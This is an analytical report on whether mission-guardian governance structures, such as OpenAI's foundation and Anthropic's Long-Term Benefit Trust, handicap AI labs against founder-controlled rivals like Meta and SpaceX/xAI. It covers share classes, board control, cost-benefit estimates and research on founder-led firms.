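# Whether checks on power put AI labs at a disadvantage against founder-controlled rivals

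## Who can overrule whom at the leading AI developers

The companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems differ in who has final authority over company decisions. A nonprofit foundation appoints the directors of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. At Anthropic, the maker of Claude, a trust whose members have no financial stake in the company chooses most of the board. SpaceX became an AI developer when it took over Elon Musk's company xAI in 2026. It and Meta each have one founder who holds the deciding votes.

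Some people in the industry and in company law doubt that outside bodies with the power to block an AI company's decisions can last. They argue that such a body makes the company lose money, staff and time, so founder-run rivals will pull ahead, and that only legislation could keep these bodies in place. Whether they are right depends partly on what powers the bodies have under company law.

### How control of a company works

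By default, a corporation's shareholders elect a board of directors, the board picks and supervises the chief executive, and the chief executive and other leaders hire everyone else. Anthropic described this arrangement in a 2023 post introducing its trust, and added that only shareholders may elect, remove or sue directors. A member of the public who thinks the company is behaving recklessly has no such right. The board can therefore dismiss the chief executive, and whoever controls most of the shareholder votes has power over the board.

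Supervoting shares carry more votes than their share of the profits would give, so a founder can control a company while owning a small part of it. If a founder's shares have ten votes each and everyone else's have one, a founder who owns a fraction *s* of the shares has 10*s* / (10*s* + 1 − *s*) of the votes. Owning more than one eleventh of the shares, or about 9.1%, gives the founder a majority, and owning 13% gives about 60% of the votes. Mark Zuckerberg holds more than half of Meta's votes with less than 15% of its shares, according to The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*, which describes extra votes as common practice among technology founders.

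A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose directors must by law balance shareholders' returns with a stated public purpose. In La Nación's *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, illustrated the difference with Musk's purchase of Twitter. Musk bid so far above the value Twitter's advisers put on the company that its directors would have breached their duty to shareholders by refusing, whatever they thought of him as an owner. Directors of a PBC could have considered factors other than price.

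Public benefit corporation (PBC) status does not give anyone new the power to hold directors to the company's stated purpose. Anthropic made this point in 2023 when it explained why it wanted a trust in addition to its PBC status. A company can also give up the status, as xAI did in 2024 after registering as a benefit corporation in Nevada the year before. In a law review article, Fan and Nguyen trace the structures of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to concern about AI safety, so the same concern has produced a nonprofit parent at OpenAI, a trust at Anthropic and a company controlled by one man at xAI.

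Stock exchanges normally require a listed company to have a majority of independent directors, and independent committees to set pay and nominate new directors. Nasdaq relaxes these rules for a "controlled company", in which one holder or group has more than half of the votes for directors. Investors in such a company can still sell their shares, but they cannot count on a board independent of the controlling holder.

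### Checked governance and founder control

In this report, a lab has checked governance if at least one body can block major decisions or remove the leadership, and the chief executive or founder cannot appoint or dismiss that body at will. A lab is founder-controlled if one founder, or a small bloc of founders, holds enough votes to decide who sits on the board.

Neither definition depends on motive. Microsoft counts as checked because it has no dominant shareholder and its board can dismiss its chief executive, even though the investors behind that check mostly want returns. OpenAI's foundation and Anthropic's trust are a narrower kind of check, the mission guardian, which is a person or body that investors do not choose and that can put a company's mission ahead of investors' returns. Most of the dispute about AI labs concerns mission guardians, since few people expect competition to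 eliminate ordinary boards that answer to investors.

### The main developers in late 2026

The table shows who holds which power at seven developers. Alphabet (Google's parent), Meta and SpaceX are listed companies and must disclose their large voting blocs. The entries for DeepSeek and Thinking Machines Lab are less certain because they rest on Chinese company records and press reports from 2025.

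| Developer | Who elects most directors | Who can dismiss the chief executive | Largest block of votes | Legal form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The OpenAI Foundation, which appoints all of them | The board, whose members the Foundation can replace at any time | The Foundation, in board elections | PBC under a nonprofit |
| Anthropic | The Long-Term Benefit Trust: four of seven, one of them only with a board committee's consent | The board; the trust has no direct power to do so | Seven founders jointly, with 50.1% of the general vote | PBC with a trust |
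| Google (Alphabet) | Shareholders, among whom Larry Page and Sergey Brin have just over half the votes | The board, which Page and Brin can replace | Page and Brin together | Ordinary corporation |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg | The board, which Zuckerberg can replace | Zuckerberg | Ordinary corporation |
| SpaceX (with xAI) | Elon Musk | The board, which Musk can replace | Musk, through supervoting shares | Ordinary corporation |
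| DeepSeek | Liang Wenfeng, its founder | In effect, only Liang | Liang, with roughly 84% in company records | Chinese limited liability company |
| Thinking Machines Lab | Not public in full | The board, where founder Mira Murati reportedly has a deciding vote | Murati and her founding team, reportedly | PBC |

Four of the seven give a founder, or a pair of founders, a majority of the shareholders' votes. Thinking Machines Lab, which Murati started after leaving OpenAI, gives her similar control through its board, where her vote outweighs those of the other directors combined, according to 2025 press reports. The company is a PBC, like OpenAI and Anthropic, so PBC status is a poor guide to who can overrule whom.

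### Anthropic's five classes of shares

Anthropic listed on Nasdaq in November 2026. Its prospectus, the document that a company files before it sells shares to the public, sets out five classes of common stock, of which only one was for sale. The accounts in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* and NDTV Profit agree on what each does:

- Class A is the stock that the public can buy. Each share has one vote, and all of them together make up 49.9% of the general vote, meaning the vote on matters that go to shareholders at large, including the election of some directors.
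- Class F is a single share with 50.1% of the general vote and no claim on profits. It belongs to Founder LLC, a company whose members are Anthropic's seven co-founders.
- Class T is a single share, also without a claim on profits, that lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust elect and remove a majority of the board. It has almost no other voting rights.
- Class N goes mainly to business partners and carries a claim on profits but no general vote. It generally turns into Class A when the holder transfers it to an unrelated buyer.
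- Class E goes to employees other than the founders and votes only on a few special matters.

Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, also names the New York Times as a model. Class F does for Anthropic's founders what supervoting stock does for Zuckerberg and Musk. Class T looks more like the special class of Times stock that lets the Ochs-Sulzberger family elect about 70% of the directors, except that the family profits from the company and Anthropic's trustees do not.

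Class F is stronger than the usual supervoting share in one respect, because its 50.1% of the vote stays fixed however many Class A shares there are. A founder whose shares carry ten votes each loses control by selling enough of them, or if the company issues enough new stock. The founders' own Class A holdings add to the 50.1%. UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights through Founder LLC* reports Anthropic's statement that the structure as a whole has no direct precedent among public companies, and its warning that the trust and the founders may have interests that differ from those of other shareholders.

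Outside investors have the least power. Amazon and Google are two of the largest outside holders of Anthropic stock, with 14.6% and 13.4% after the offering, according to Zinner (2026) in *Anthropic After the IPO*, a newsletter article based on the final prospectus. Both hold Class N stock and have no say in who sits on the board. Their contracts to supply Anthropic with computing capacity give them other rights, though Zinner notes that this does not show that a supplier has used those rights as pressure.

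Anthropic's seven founders jointly control its Class F share. Each has one vote in Founder LLC, and a majority of the seven directs how the share votes, so Dario Amodei, the chief executive, needs three allies. The founders also own similar stakes. The prospectus lists between 241 million and 245 million Class A shares for each, counting certain options and similar rights. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* describes a draft, reported by Reuters, under which a founder leaves the LLC by quitting, dying, selling too many shares or being removed for cause. Once two or fewer founders or their successors remain, a transition begins, and the special share lapses about three years later, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026). The board would then split into three groups with three-year terms, according to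 a Reuters report carried by KSL. Only about a third of the seats would come up in any year, so ordinary shareholders still would not gain control quickly.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has five seats, one of which was vacant when the company filed its final prospectus. Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees in 2023. Since then, sitting trustees have chosen new ones by majority vote, after notifying the board's nominating committee, for one-year terms that can be renewed without limit. Neil "Buddy" Shah, a global health leader, chairs the trust, and its members include Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve. The trust could be a real check because the founders can neither appoint a trustee nor remove one by vote.

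In December 2023 the trust elected one of Anthropic's five directors, a company spokesperson told TheWrap (*After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*). By 2026 it had the right to elect four of seven. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a 2026 post by loops on the forum LessWrong, describes the board just before the listing. Common shareholders had elected Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and his sister Daniela, the company's president, while preferred investors had elected one director. The trust had filled three of its four seats, with Reed Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix, Chris Liddell, a former White House official, and Vas Narasimhan, the head of Novartis. Because the fourth seat was empty, the board was split three to three in October 2026, and the company's charter gave the chief executive the casting vote in a tie. Amodei would therefore have prevailed if the trust's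 directors had opposed the other three.

The listing replaced the preferred investors' board seat with one that shareholders fill by general vote. The founders hold a majority of that vote, so they now decide all three seats that the trust does not control.

Anthropic's trust can fill only three of its four board seats on its own. La Nación reports that the trust nominates the holder of the fourth, but that no one can be appointed to that seat or removed from it without the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders look set to control. Daniela Amodei, one of the founders, sits on that committee. Nasdaq's rules allow this because Anthropic is a controlled company and so does not need an independent nominating committee. Anthropic is a controlled company because the trust can elect a majority of the board, so the trust's own power is the legal basis for letting a founder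 sit on the committee that limits it.

The limit would matter if, for example, the trustees lost confidence in Dario Amodei. They could not dismiss him themselves, as Anthropic's spokesperson said in 2023 and as NDTV Profit finds is still true under the prospectus. They could replace three directors at once with people who share their view, but for a fourth vote they would have to persuade the director in the seventh seat or get the committee's consent to a new one. With four votes, the board could dismiss Amodei as chief executive. He would remain a director, because the general vote fills his seat, but the founders could not use their 50.1% to reinstate him, because that share elects only three directors.

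The decisive person would be someone both sides had accepted and neither could remove alone. Gadinis, the Berkeley professor, makes the same point more cautiously, arguing that trustees who disagree with management must remove directors and may not manage to remove a majority. A Los Angeles Times columnist calls the founders' control "impregnable" by design, which is right about shareholder votes but too categorical about the boardroom. A kill switch, a clause that lets a large majority of shareholders abolish the body guarding a company's mission, adds further uncertainty. The commentator thezvi concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

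Except in a crisis, the trust exerts its influence through the directors it picks. According to KSL, Liddell and Narasimhan make up the board's safety and risk committee. The trust chose both of them as directors.

### The OpenAI Foundation's powers

OpenAI's commercial arm took its present form, OpenAI Group PBC, in October 2025. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities in their states, could have contested the restructuring but let it go ahead on conditions. It left the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit at the top, with about 26% of the shares, slightly less than Microsoft, but the Foundation also has rights that do not depend on the size of its stake. It appoints all the for-profit company's directors and can replace any of them at any time. Its safety and security committee can require the company to hold back a model even if the company's own risk thresholds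 would allow its release. When the company's directors decide on safety and security, they must consider only the mission, not shareholders' returns.

On paper, the OpenAI Foundation has much more power than Anthropic's trustees. It controls all the board seats, no committee of founders can withhold consent, and its safety committee can stop a release without first replacing anyone. The nonprofit's board has used its power before, dismissing OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, though he was back within five days, as TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* recounts.

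The weak point of OpenAI's structure is the overlap between its two boards. When the structure began, almost all of the Foundation's directors, including Altman, also sat on the board of the for-profit company. To overrule the company, they would have had to reverse decisions they had approved themselves. The main exception was Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University who leads the safety committee. To address this, the attorneys general gave the Foundation a year to have at least two directors, including Kolter, who did not serve on both boards, though two is still a small number. The terms could also change. One critic of the arrangement told Fortune (2026) that he would not be surprised if OpenAI's structure led to a poor valuation in a public offering and the company asked the attorneys general to modify the October 2025 agreement.

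### Cases that strain the definitions

Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, is a hired manager whom the board can dismiss. But Page and Brin, who no longer manage the company, can together elect the whole board, so they could replace any director who blocked something they wanted. Because no one can overrule them, Google is under founder control by the definitions above, even in years when they don't use that control. The practical difference from Meta is still large. At Meta, the person who wants to release a product is also the person who could forbid it, while Google's chief executive has to keep two other people content. Founder control at Google also depends on Page and Brin agreeing, since neither has a majority alone.

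Anthropic satisfies part of each definition. Its founders hold a majority of the general vote, but that vote does not fill most of the board's seats, so they fall short of strict founder control. They cannot appoint or dismiss its trust, but the trust can remove the leadership only with the help of a director whom the founders' side has approved. Each side can count on a veto over different things. Under Delaware law a merger normally needs the approval of both the board and the shareholders. The founders can block any sale of the company in the shareholder vote, and the four directors elected by the trust can block one in the boardroom if they all vote together. The chief executive needs neither vote for daily choices about products, research and spending, so in those matters the company works much as a founder-run one does unless the board steps in. I would not call the trust decorative,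 but its strongest power depends on a fourth director whose vote no one outside the company can predict.

The two terms therefore work best as the ends of a scale, and a fair way to place a company on it is to ask what it would take to overrule its leader. At Meta, SpaceX and DeepSeek, only a court or a government could do it. At Google, the two founders would have to agree to it. At Anthropic, the trustees would have to replace directors and win over one more director. At OpenAI, a vote of the Foundation's board would be enough, but only if enough members were willing to vote against the company. Most of them also sat on the company's own board when the structure began.

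Anthropic falls between the two types, so its success or failure in raising money and hiring researchers is not clean evidence for either. Investors and staff who join it accept both a trust and a founders' majority.

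## The handicap argument, premise by premise

The claim that competition will strip AI labs of their checks combines several smaller claims, and a person can accept one and reject the next. In order, they are:

1. A body that can overrule management sometimes delays or forbids something profitable.
2. Investors, researchers and customers therefore favour labs without such a body.
3. Leadership in AI depends on capital, talent and speed.
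4. Labs that fall behind drop their checks or disappear.
5. Checks therefore survive only if the law imposes them on every lab.

McDonnell and Rozenshtein (2024), two law professors at the University of Minnesota, come close to making the whole argument in *The Promise and Perils of Nontraditional Corporate AI Governance*. They accept that a nonprofit board may do a particular lab more good than harm, but doubt that the lab can keep its safety promises while for-profit rivals race ahead. They compare such labs with for-profit companies in general, and some of their reasons apply better than others to the narrower comparison with founder-controlled rivals.

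### The same lab with and without its check

A governance handicap is the capital, talent or speed that a lab loses because of its check, compared with the same lab without one. Nobody can observe one lab both ways, so people compare two different labs. The gap in, say, money raised between a founder-controlled lab F and a checked lab C has two parts:

gap = (C without its check − C as it is) + (F − C without its check)

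Only the first bracket is the handicap. The second contains every other difference between the two companies, such as their products, founders and access to chips.

Anthropic's successful stock market listing doesn't settle whether its trust puts it at a disadvantage. Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion, against $75 billion for SpaceX in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The lab with a trust raised more than the lab that Musk controls, but it might have raised even more without the trust. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) credited the company's lead largely to its early focus on business customers. Weak results don't settle the question either. Anthropic's revenue grew by 45% in the third quarter of 2026, which thezvi considers disappointing by the company's standards and attributes mainly to its models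 having slipped against those of its rivals, an explanation that, like Axios', doesn't involve the trustees.

### Who argues each premise, and who denies it

**Checks delay or forbid profitable things.** A check can cost a lab money in two ways. Getting approval takes time and effort, even when the answer is yes, and the checking body may forbid or postpone something profitable. If a lab requires approval for every release, the approval process usually costs little each time. Refusals are rare but can be very expensive. Some of the losses go unrecorded because staff stop proposing projects that they expect the body to reject.

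The main evidence of costly refusals comes from *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (2026), by Jesse Fried, a law professor at Harvard, and Idan Reiter, a researcher there. When Unilever bought the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it left the brand's social mission to an independent board, which later tried to end sales in the territories occupied by Israel. According to Governance Intelligence, Fried and Reiter argue that the dispute contributed to billions of dollars in lost market value at Unilever. Unilever then transferred rights to the brand so that the sales could continue. Fried and Reiter call this outcome "double trouble" because investors lost money and the board did not get what it wanted. They see a similar pattern in the OpenAI board's attempt to remove Altman in 2023. The Unilever figure deserves some caution because it has the same counterfactual problem.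 Unilever sold many other brands, so it is hard to separate the effect of one dispute from everything else that moved its share price.

Sceptics doubt that the checks forbid much. According to *Superstar CEOs and Corporate Law* (2023), even directors with no ties to a star chief executive may be unable to stand up to one, which helps to explain why sophisticated investors failed to restrain the founders of Uber and WeWork. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that Anthropic had not publicly shown that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked. *AI Governance*, by the venture capital fund Variant, notes that the trust appears to have no right to block a release. If these critics are right, the checks barely restrict labs and protect almost nothing. The handicap argument would then fail at its first step, but there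 would be little reason to keep the checks.

A delayed release counts against a check on power only if management would have released the model earlier without the check. Anthropic told investors that it regularly makes judgement calls about whether a model is safe enough to release, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. Managers at a lab without a trust overseeing it make such calls too.

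**Investors, researchers and customers favour labs without checks.** Variant, an investor, argues that any control that keeps a mission out of investors' reach can make a company harder to finance, because control is part of what investors pay for. McDonnell and Rozenshtein expect for-profit rivals to raise more money and to lure away engineers, either with higher pay or with the chance to build bigger systems sooner. That chance could attract even engineers who worry about the risks. Customers have no obvious reason to dislike a trust itself, and would leave only if it made the products late or worse.

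Much of the argument about investors compares guardians with shareholder control rather than founder control. Fried and Reiter object that self-appointed guardians may override the investors who paid for the company, but a founder with a majority of the votes can override them too. Anthropic warned in its registration statement that its structure may make it hard for voting shareholders to replace directors and managers (Jarvis 2026, *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs*). People who buy shares in Meta or SpaceX face the same difficulty. An investor who dislikes being powerless has a reason to prefer the founder only if he expects the founder to care more about profit than the guardians do, which is a guess about particular people.

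The trust's designers deny that profit and mission must conflict. In Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), they call the trust a "modest experiment" through which Anthropic hopes to achieve both. They also gave investors some protection through a kill switch, which requires a larger majority of stockholders as time passes. Fried and Reiter think that the risk they describe can explain why Anthropic adopted it. Investors therefore accepted a check that they could remove together, which is weaker evidence against the handicap argument than accepting a permanent one would be. Even so, they put $65 billion into Anthropic in May 2026 at a valuation of $965 billion, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO in Race With OpenAI* (2026). Analysts at PitchBook (2026) thought governance could still affect the price.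 They scored Anthropic 8.0 on it, with a possible range of 5.5 to 8.5 once the prospectus came out, the widest range on their scorecard.

**Leadership depends on capital, talent and speed.** Few people dispute this, but they disagree about which of the three is scarce. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) argues that a lab that pauses alone could lose years of work and its place at the frontier, and that investors have priced in speed. Anthropic's accounts suggest that cash was not its bottleneck. It had raised $141.1 billion by the end of June 2026 and still held about $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments, according to figures thezvi quotes. He reads the company's prospectus as claiming that it will lose to rivals unless it automates its own research. If so, a check that slowed that research would do more harm than one that put off some investors.

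**Labs that fall behind drop their checks or disappear.** *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the Harvard Law Review, uses the term "amoral drift" for the feared slide of mission-driven companies back towards profit-seeking. OpenAI's early history fits best. It began as a nonprofit, found that donations did not cover its needs, and created a for-profit arm that could take investors' money. In 2024 McDonnell and Rozenshtein feared that it would abandon nonprofit control. The 2025 restructuring left the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation in control, but only on conditions set by the attorneys general. The case therefore weakens the claim that competition removes checks, and it supports the view that checks need legal backing.

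Other cases fit less well. Google had promised the founders of DeepMind, the AI lab it bought in 2014, an independent ethics board. The board met once before Google replaced it, according to Variant, and DeepMind had not fallen behind. In 2024 Microsoft hired the chief executive and most of the staff of Inflection, a PBC that made chatbots. Inflection nearly disappeared, which shows that this can also happen to labs without a mission guardian. OpenAI and Anthropic have both stayed near the front, so nobody has yet seen what an AI lab with a mission guardian does after losing for a long time.

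On the day of the listing, Amodei promised that Anthropic would take as long as safety required. "We will not bend to either business or political pressure", he wrote in a message carried by Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. The company had just received about $79 billion. thezvi concludes from the prospectus that Anthropic will not slow its progress unless the rest of the industry does the same.

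**Only law can preserve checks.** McDonnell and Rozenshtein want governments to favour labs with stronger governance so that these labs can keep up. According to *AI corporate governance and Ben & Jerry’s risk*, Altiorem's summary of their paper, Fried and Reiter conclude that regulators should not count on most firms to install mission guardians voluntarily, at least without a kill switch. But someone could accept every earlier premise and still look for an alternative to a mandate. In *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, Felstead (2025) proposes changes to competition law that would let labs coordinate, for instance by agreeing to pause development when a model crosses a danger threshold. Rosenbacke and colleagues coded fifty older mechanisms of control and found that almost every one began as a single rule that one party adopted without waiting for the others.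 They still put a law at the end of the process, to make the arrangements last. Variant advises founders to write the checks in early, while they lose little by giving up control, and to let the stronger ones take effect at later milestones.

### When a check pays for itself

Even if a check costs something, the lab may come out ahead. A rough formula sets the yearly costs against the yearly benefits:

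Cost = (releases × months of delay × value of a month) + (probability of a refusal × loss from it)

Benefit = (reduction in the probability of a disaster × the lab's loss from it) + extra sales won by trust

Each quantity is the difference between a lab with a check and the same lab without it. The months of delay, for example, include only the time the check adds beyond the tests the lab would run anyway.

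Suppose an imaginary lab has $80 billion in yearly sales. The numbers in this example are invented, but a lab of that size is plausible. Anthropic had revenue of $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, about half of it in the last three (Moran 2026, *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*). The imaginary lab releases six models a year. Its check on power delays each release by a quarter of a month, and each month of delay costs $0.5 billion. There is also a 5% chance each year that the checking body refuses something worth $10 billion. In return, the check lowers by one percentage point the yearly probability of a disaster that would cost the lab $50 billion, and the customer trust it earns adds 1% to sales.

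| | Calculation | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of procedure | 6 × 0.25 × $0.5bn | $0.75bn |
| Cost of refusal | 5% × $10bn | $0.50bn |
| **Total cost** | | **$1.25bn** |
| Disasters avoided | 1% × $50bn | $0.50bn |
| Sales won by trust | 1% × $80bn | $0.80bn |
| **Total benefit** | | **$1.30bn** |

The lab gains only $0.05 billion a year. A quarter of a month is about seven and a half days, and the gain disappears at just over eight. At nine days the lab loses roughly $0.1 billion. The trust term is also generous because it counts sales, not profit. If the lab keeps only half of each extra dollar, the benefit falls to $0.9 billion and the check loses money.

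The formula leaves out the price of capital, which could outweigh everything in it. Suppose a lab raises $65 billion in a year, as Anthropic did in a single round, and investors value it 1% lower because of the check. The existing owners must then give up about $0.65 billion more in shares to raise the same sum, which is thirteen times the gain in the example.

The value of avoiding a disaster could far exceed the cost of the check. Anthropic was worth around $1.5 trillion at its offer price, according to Hindustan Times. If a disaster would wipe out a company of that size, lowering its yearly probability by one percentage point would be worth $15 billion a year to the owners, or twelve times the cost of the check. At such valuations, whether the check benefits owners on balance depends almost entirely on whether a trust or foundation makes ruin less likely, and nobody has measured that.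 A founder who believed the estimate would slow down even without a check, so the check is worth most to owners when the person in charge underestimates the danger.

The points so far concern only the effects on the lab itself. McDonnell and Rozenshtein describe AI safety as one giant negative externality, a harm that falls on people outside the transaction. In CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, David Hsu, a professor at the Wharton School, made a related point when he called the dangers in Anthropic's filing "a governance issue with potentially societal consequences".

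Without the extra sales in the example, the check costs the lab $0.75 billion a year more than it brings in, so a lab that counted only its own money would abolish it. But if the disaster would also do $500 billion of damage to outsiders, cutting its annual probability by one percentage point prevents another $5 billion of expected harm a year, for a net gain to society of $4.25 billion a year. The check is worth having for society once the damage to outsiders exceeds $75 billion.

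Delaying a model also harms customers and patients who would have benefited from it sooner, and the lab's lost sales do not capture all of that harm. A careful lab's restraint also protects outsiders less if its customers move to a careless rival. If half of the danger it avoids reappears elsewhere, the damage to outsiders has to exceed $150 billion before the check is worthwhile. Competition therefore raises the check's cost to the lab and reduces its benefit to everyone else.

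### Evidence from fewer than ten labs

Each premise could in principle be tested.

| Premise | What would support it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Checks delay or forbid profitable things | Records of releases or deals that a checking body stopped against management's wishes | Years of records in which the body changed no decision |
| Investors, researchers and customers favour labs without checks | Worse financing terms, resignations or lost orders just after a lab strengthens its check | No change after a lab strengthens or weakens its check |
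| Leadership depends on capital, talent and speed | Labs that have less money or release later lose their customers for good | A poorer, slower lab takes the lead through better product choices |
| Lagging labs drop their checks or disappear | A lab weakens its check after losing ground, with competition as the stated reason | A lab keeps its check through a long period behind its rivals |
| Only law preserves checks | Checks vanish where the law is silent and last where it requires them | Checks survive for many years among competing labs with no legal duty to have them |

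Few of these records exist, and fewer than ten labs could supply them. Of the seven developers compared earlier, only OpenAI and Anthropic have a mission guardian. Suppose governance makes no difference and every ranking of the seven is equally likely. There are 21 ways to pick two labs out of seven, so these two would take the top two places by chance once in 21 times, or 4.8%, and the bottom two just as often. Together, these two most extreme results would occur by chance 9.5% of the time. Statisticians commonly require less than 5% before they treat a result as more than luck, so no ranking of these seven labs could pass a test that allows for both directions.

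Even this overstates the evidence, because the labs are not independent cases. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, and both companies rely on large cloud providers for money and computing. Any trait they share could explain their success or failure just as well as their governance does.

Fried and Reiter count only one earlier company with guardians of this kind, Ben & Jerry's. The broader category of foundation-owned companies has many more examples, in Denmark and elsewhere in Europe. McDonnell and Rozenshtein report that most studies find these companies about as profitable as comparable firms, often with somewhat less risk. That evidence counts against the idea that insulation from investors ruins a business. It is weaker evidence about speed, since few of those firms face rivals that release a better product every few months.

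A handicap could also be too small to detect. The $1.25 billion cost in the example is 1.6% of the imaginary lab's sales, while Anthropic's revenue grew by 45% in a single quarter. Comparing one lab before and after a change to its check would help, because its products and people stay roughly the same. But OpenAI's restructuring and Anthropic's listing each came with new money, so the effects of the money and the governance change are hard to separate. Rosenbacke and colleagues want labs to publish how long they take to build and to check a model, and how many decisions changed after a challenge. Those figures would at least let the formula use a measured delay instead of an invented one.

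## What founder control gains and what it costs

There are so few AI labs to compare that most of the evidence on founder control comes from other companies. Economists have studied thousands of them, mainly in America, and their findings vary with the company's age and with whether they compare averages or extremes.

### Why control by one person might help

Requiring a second person to approve projects stops some bad ones, but it also stops some good ones. Adams, Almeida and Ferreira, in *Powerful CEOs and Their Impact on Corporate Performance*, take this idea from models by Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz. Suppose a founder who decides alone approves 80% of good projects and 30% of bad ones. If an equally able director must also agree, and the two judge independently, the company approves only 64% of the good projects (0.8 × 0.8) and 9% of the bad ones (0.3 × 0.3). Out of every hundred projects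 of each kind, the director blocks 16 good ones and 21 bad ones that the founder would have approved. If good and bad proposals are equally common, the company does better when the founder decides alone if a good project earns more than about 1.3 times what a bad one loses (21 ÷ 16). The case for founder control in AI therefore depends on how much more good projects earn than bad ones lose.

Founders may also plan further ahead, because extra votes protect them from impatient investors who know less about the business, and because they may care about the company as a life's work. Musk has made control a condition of his effort at Tesla, where he has no extra votes. *The Governance of Dual-Class Firms* (Adams and Ferreira, 2026) quotes him saying he was uncomfortable "building a robot army here and then being ousted". He was arguing for more control at the time, so he had an interest in saying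 this. But staff may have a similar worry. In one model the paper reviews, employees put more effort into a strategy when they know that the boss is too attached to it to change course.

Meta spent $72.2 billion on data centres and other capital investment in 2025 and planned to spend as much as $145 billion in 2026. Its directors could object, but Zuckerberg chooses them. Founder control cannot fully explain this spending, because Microsoft and Amazon have also spent on this scale without a controlling founder. Control matters more once investors lose patience. The votes that protect Zuckerberg's AI spending also let him continue investing in virtual reality, which has lost Meta tens of billions of dollars since 2020.

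At xAI, Musk bet on speed. The company said it built its first large data centre, in Memphis, in 122 days in 2024. Data centres on that scale are expensive, and SpaceX's takeover gave xAI a much larger parent. Musk controlled both companies, so he was on both sides of the deal.

Founders make these bets largely with other people's money. Musk has more than 80% of the votes at SpaceX and a claim on about 42% of its profits, according to Adams and Ferreira, so other shareholders bear about 58 cents of every dollar the company wastes. Zuckerberg owns less than 15% of Meta. If Meta spent $145 billion and got nothing for it, the other shareholders would bear more than $123 billion of the loss.

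### How founder-run companies have performed

Start-ups whose founders keep control tend to be worth less. In *The Throne vs. the Kingdom*, Wasserman (2017) surveyed 6,130 American technology and life-science start-ups between 2005 and 2012. He scored each from zero to two, giving one point if a founder was still chief executive and another if founders and other insiders held more than half of the board seats. Each point was associated with a valuation 17.1% to 22.0% lower at the latest round of financing. A start-up with both points would therefore be worth about 31% to 39% less than one with neither.

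Wasserman attributes the gap to founders' lack of money, skills and contacts. People who can supply these want a say in the company in return. Lew Cirne, who founded the software company Wily Technology, gave investors three of the five board seats. They replaced him as chief executive, and his successor sold the company for $375 million. Cirne admitted that he could not have done as well, but he kept control of his next company.

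Part of the gap may exist because weak start-ups attract no investors and so stay under their founders' control, rather than because of founders' decisions. Wasserman partly dealt with this by comparing the same start-up's answers in different years, which removes the effect of constant differences between companies. It does not remove the effect of a company improving and then attracting investors who demand board seats.

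The result is the opposite among large listed companies. Fahlenbrach's *Founder-CEOs, Investment Decisions, and Stock Market Performance* (2009) examined 2,327 American companies, 361 of which had a founder as chief executive at some point between 1992 and 2002. An investor who put equal amounts into the founder-led companies would have earned 8.3% a year more than standard measures of risk would predict, or 4.4% more after allowing for industry, age and other differences. Founder-led companies also spent up to 22% more on research and development and up to 38% more on capital investment. An earlier study of 47 companies found no overall effect.

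Both findings can be true, because the founders Fahlenbrach studied had already kept their jobs through the stage that Wasserman studied. Investors had had years to replace founders who couldn't run a bigger company. A founder who still leads a large listed company is likely to be unusually good at it, so his company's results are weak evidence of what would happen if every founder kept his job.

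Neither study isolates the effect of votes. Gompers, Ishii and Metrick (2010), in *Extreme Governance*, tried to isolate it using American companies that had two classes of shares between 1995 and 2002. Insiders held on average about 60% of the votes and 40% of the claim on profits, so the researchers could estimate the effect of each separately. Company value rose with the insiders' share of profits and fell with their share of votes. In their review, Adams and Ferreira find that only the result about profits holds under every method the study used. They think the research still cannot show whether unequal voting rights raise or lower a company's value.

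Adams and Ferreira's review includes a finding by Masulis, Wang and Xie that the more insiders' share of votes exceeded their share of profits, the less shareholders gained from large capital spending. Insiders in the sample averaged 67% of the votes and 39% of the profits, a ratio of about 1.7. Zuckerberg's ratio is above 3.3, so the pattern would make Meta's data centres a poor investment for other shareholders. But the ratio rises both when a founder gains votes and when he sells shares, and Adams and Ferreira suspect that the selling may be what reduces shareholders' gains.

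The advantages of founder control also seem to fade. *The Life-Cycle of Dual Class Firm Valuation* (Cremers, Lauterbach and Pajuste, 2022) matched American companies that listed with two classes of shares between 1980 and 2019 to similar companies that had one. At the end of the listing year, Tobin's Q, roughly a company's market value divided by the book value of its assets, was 14% higher for the companies with unequal votes. The premium then shrank, and after about seven to nine years it became a discount. Over those years, the founders of these companies usually sold shares while keeping their votes. Only about a fifth of these companies moved to equal votes within a decade.

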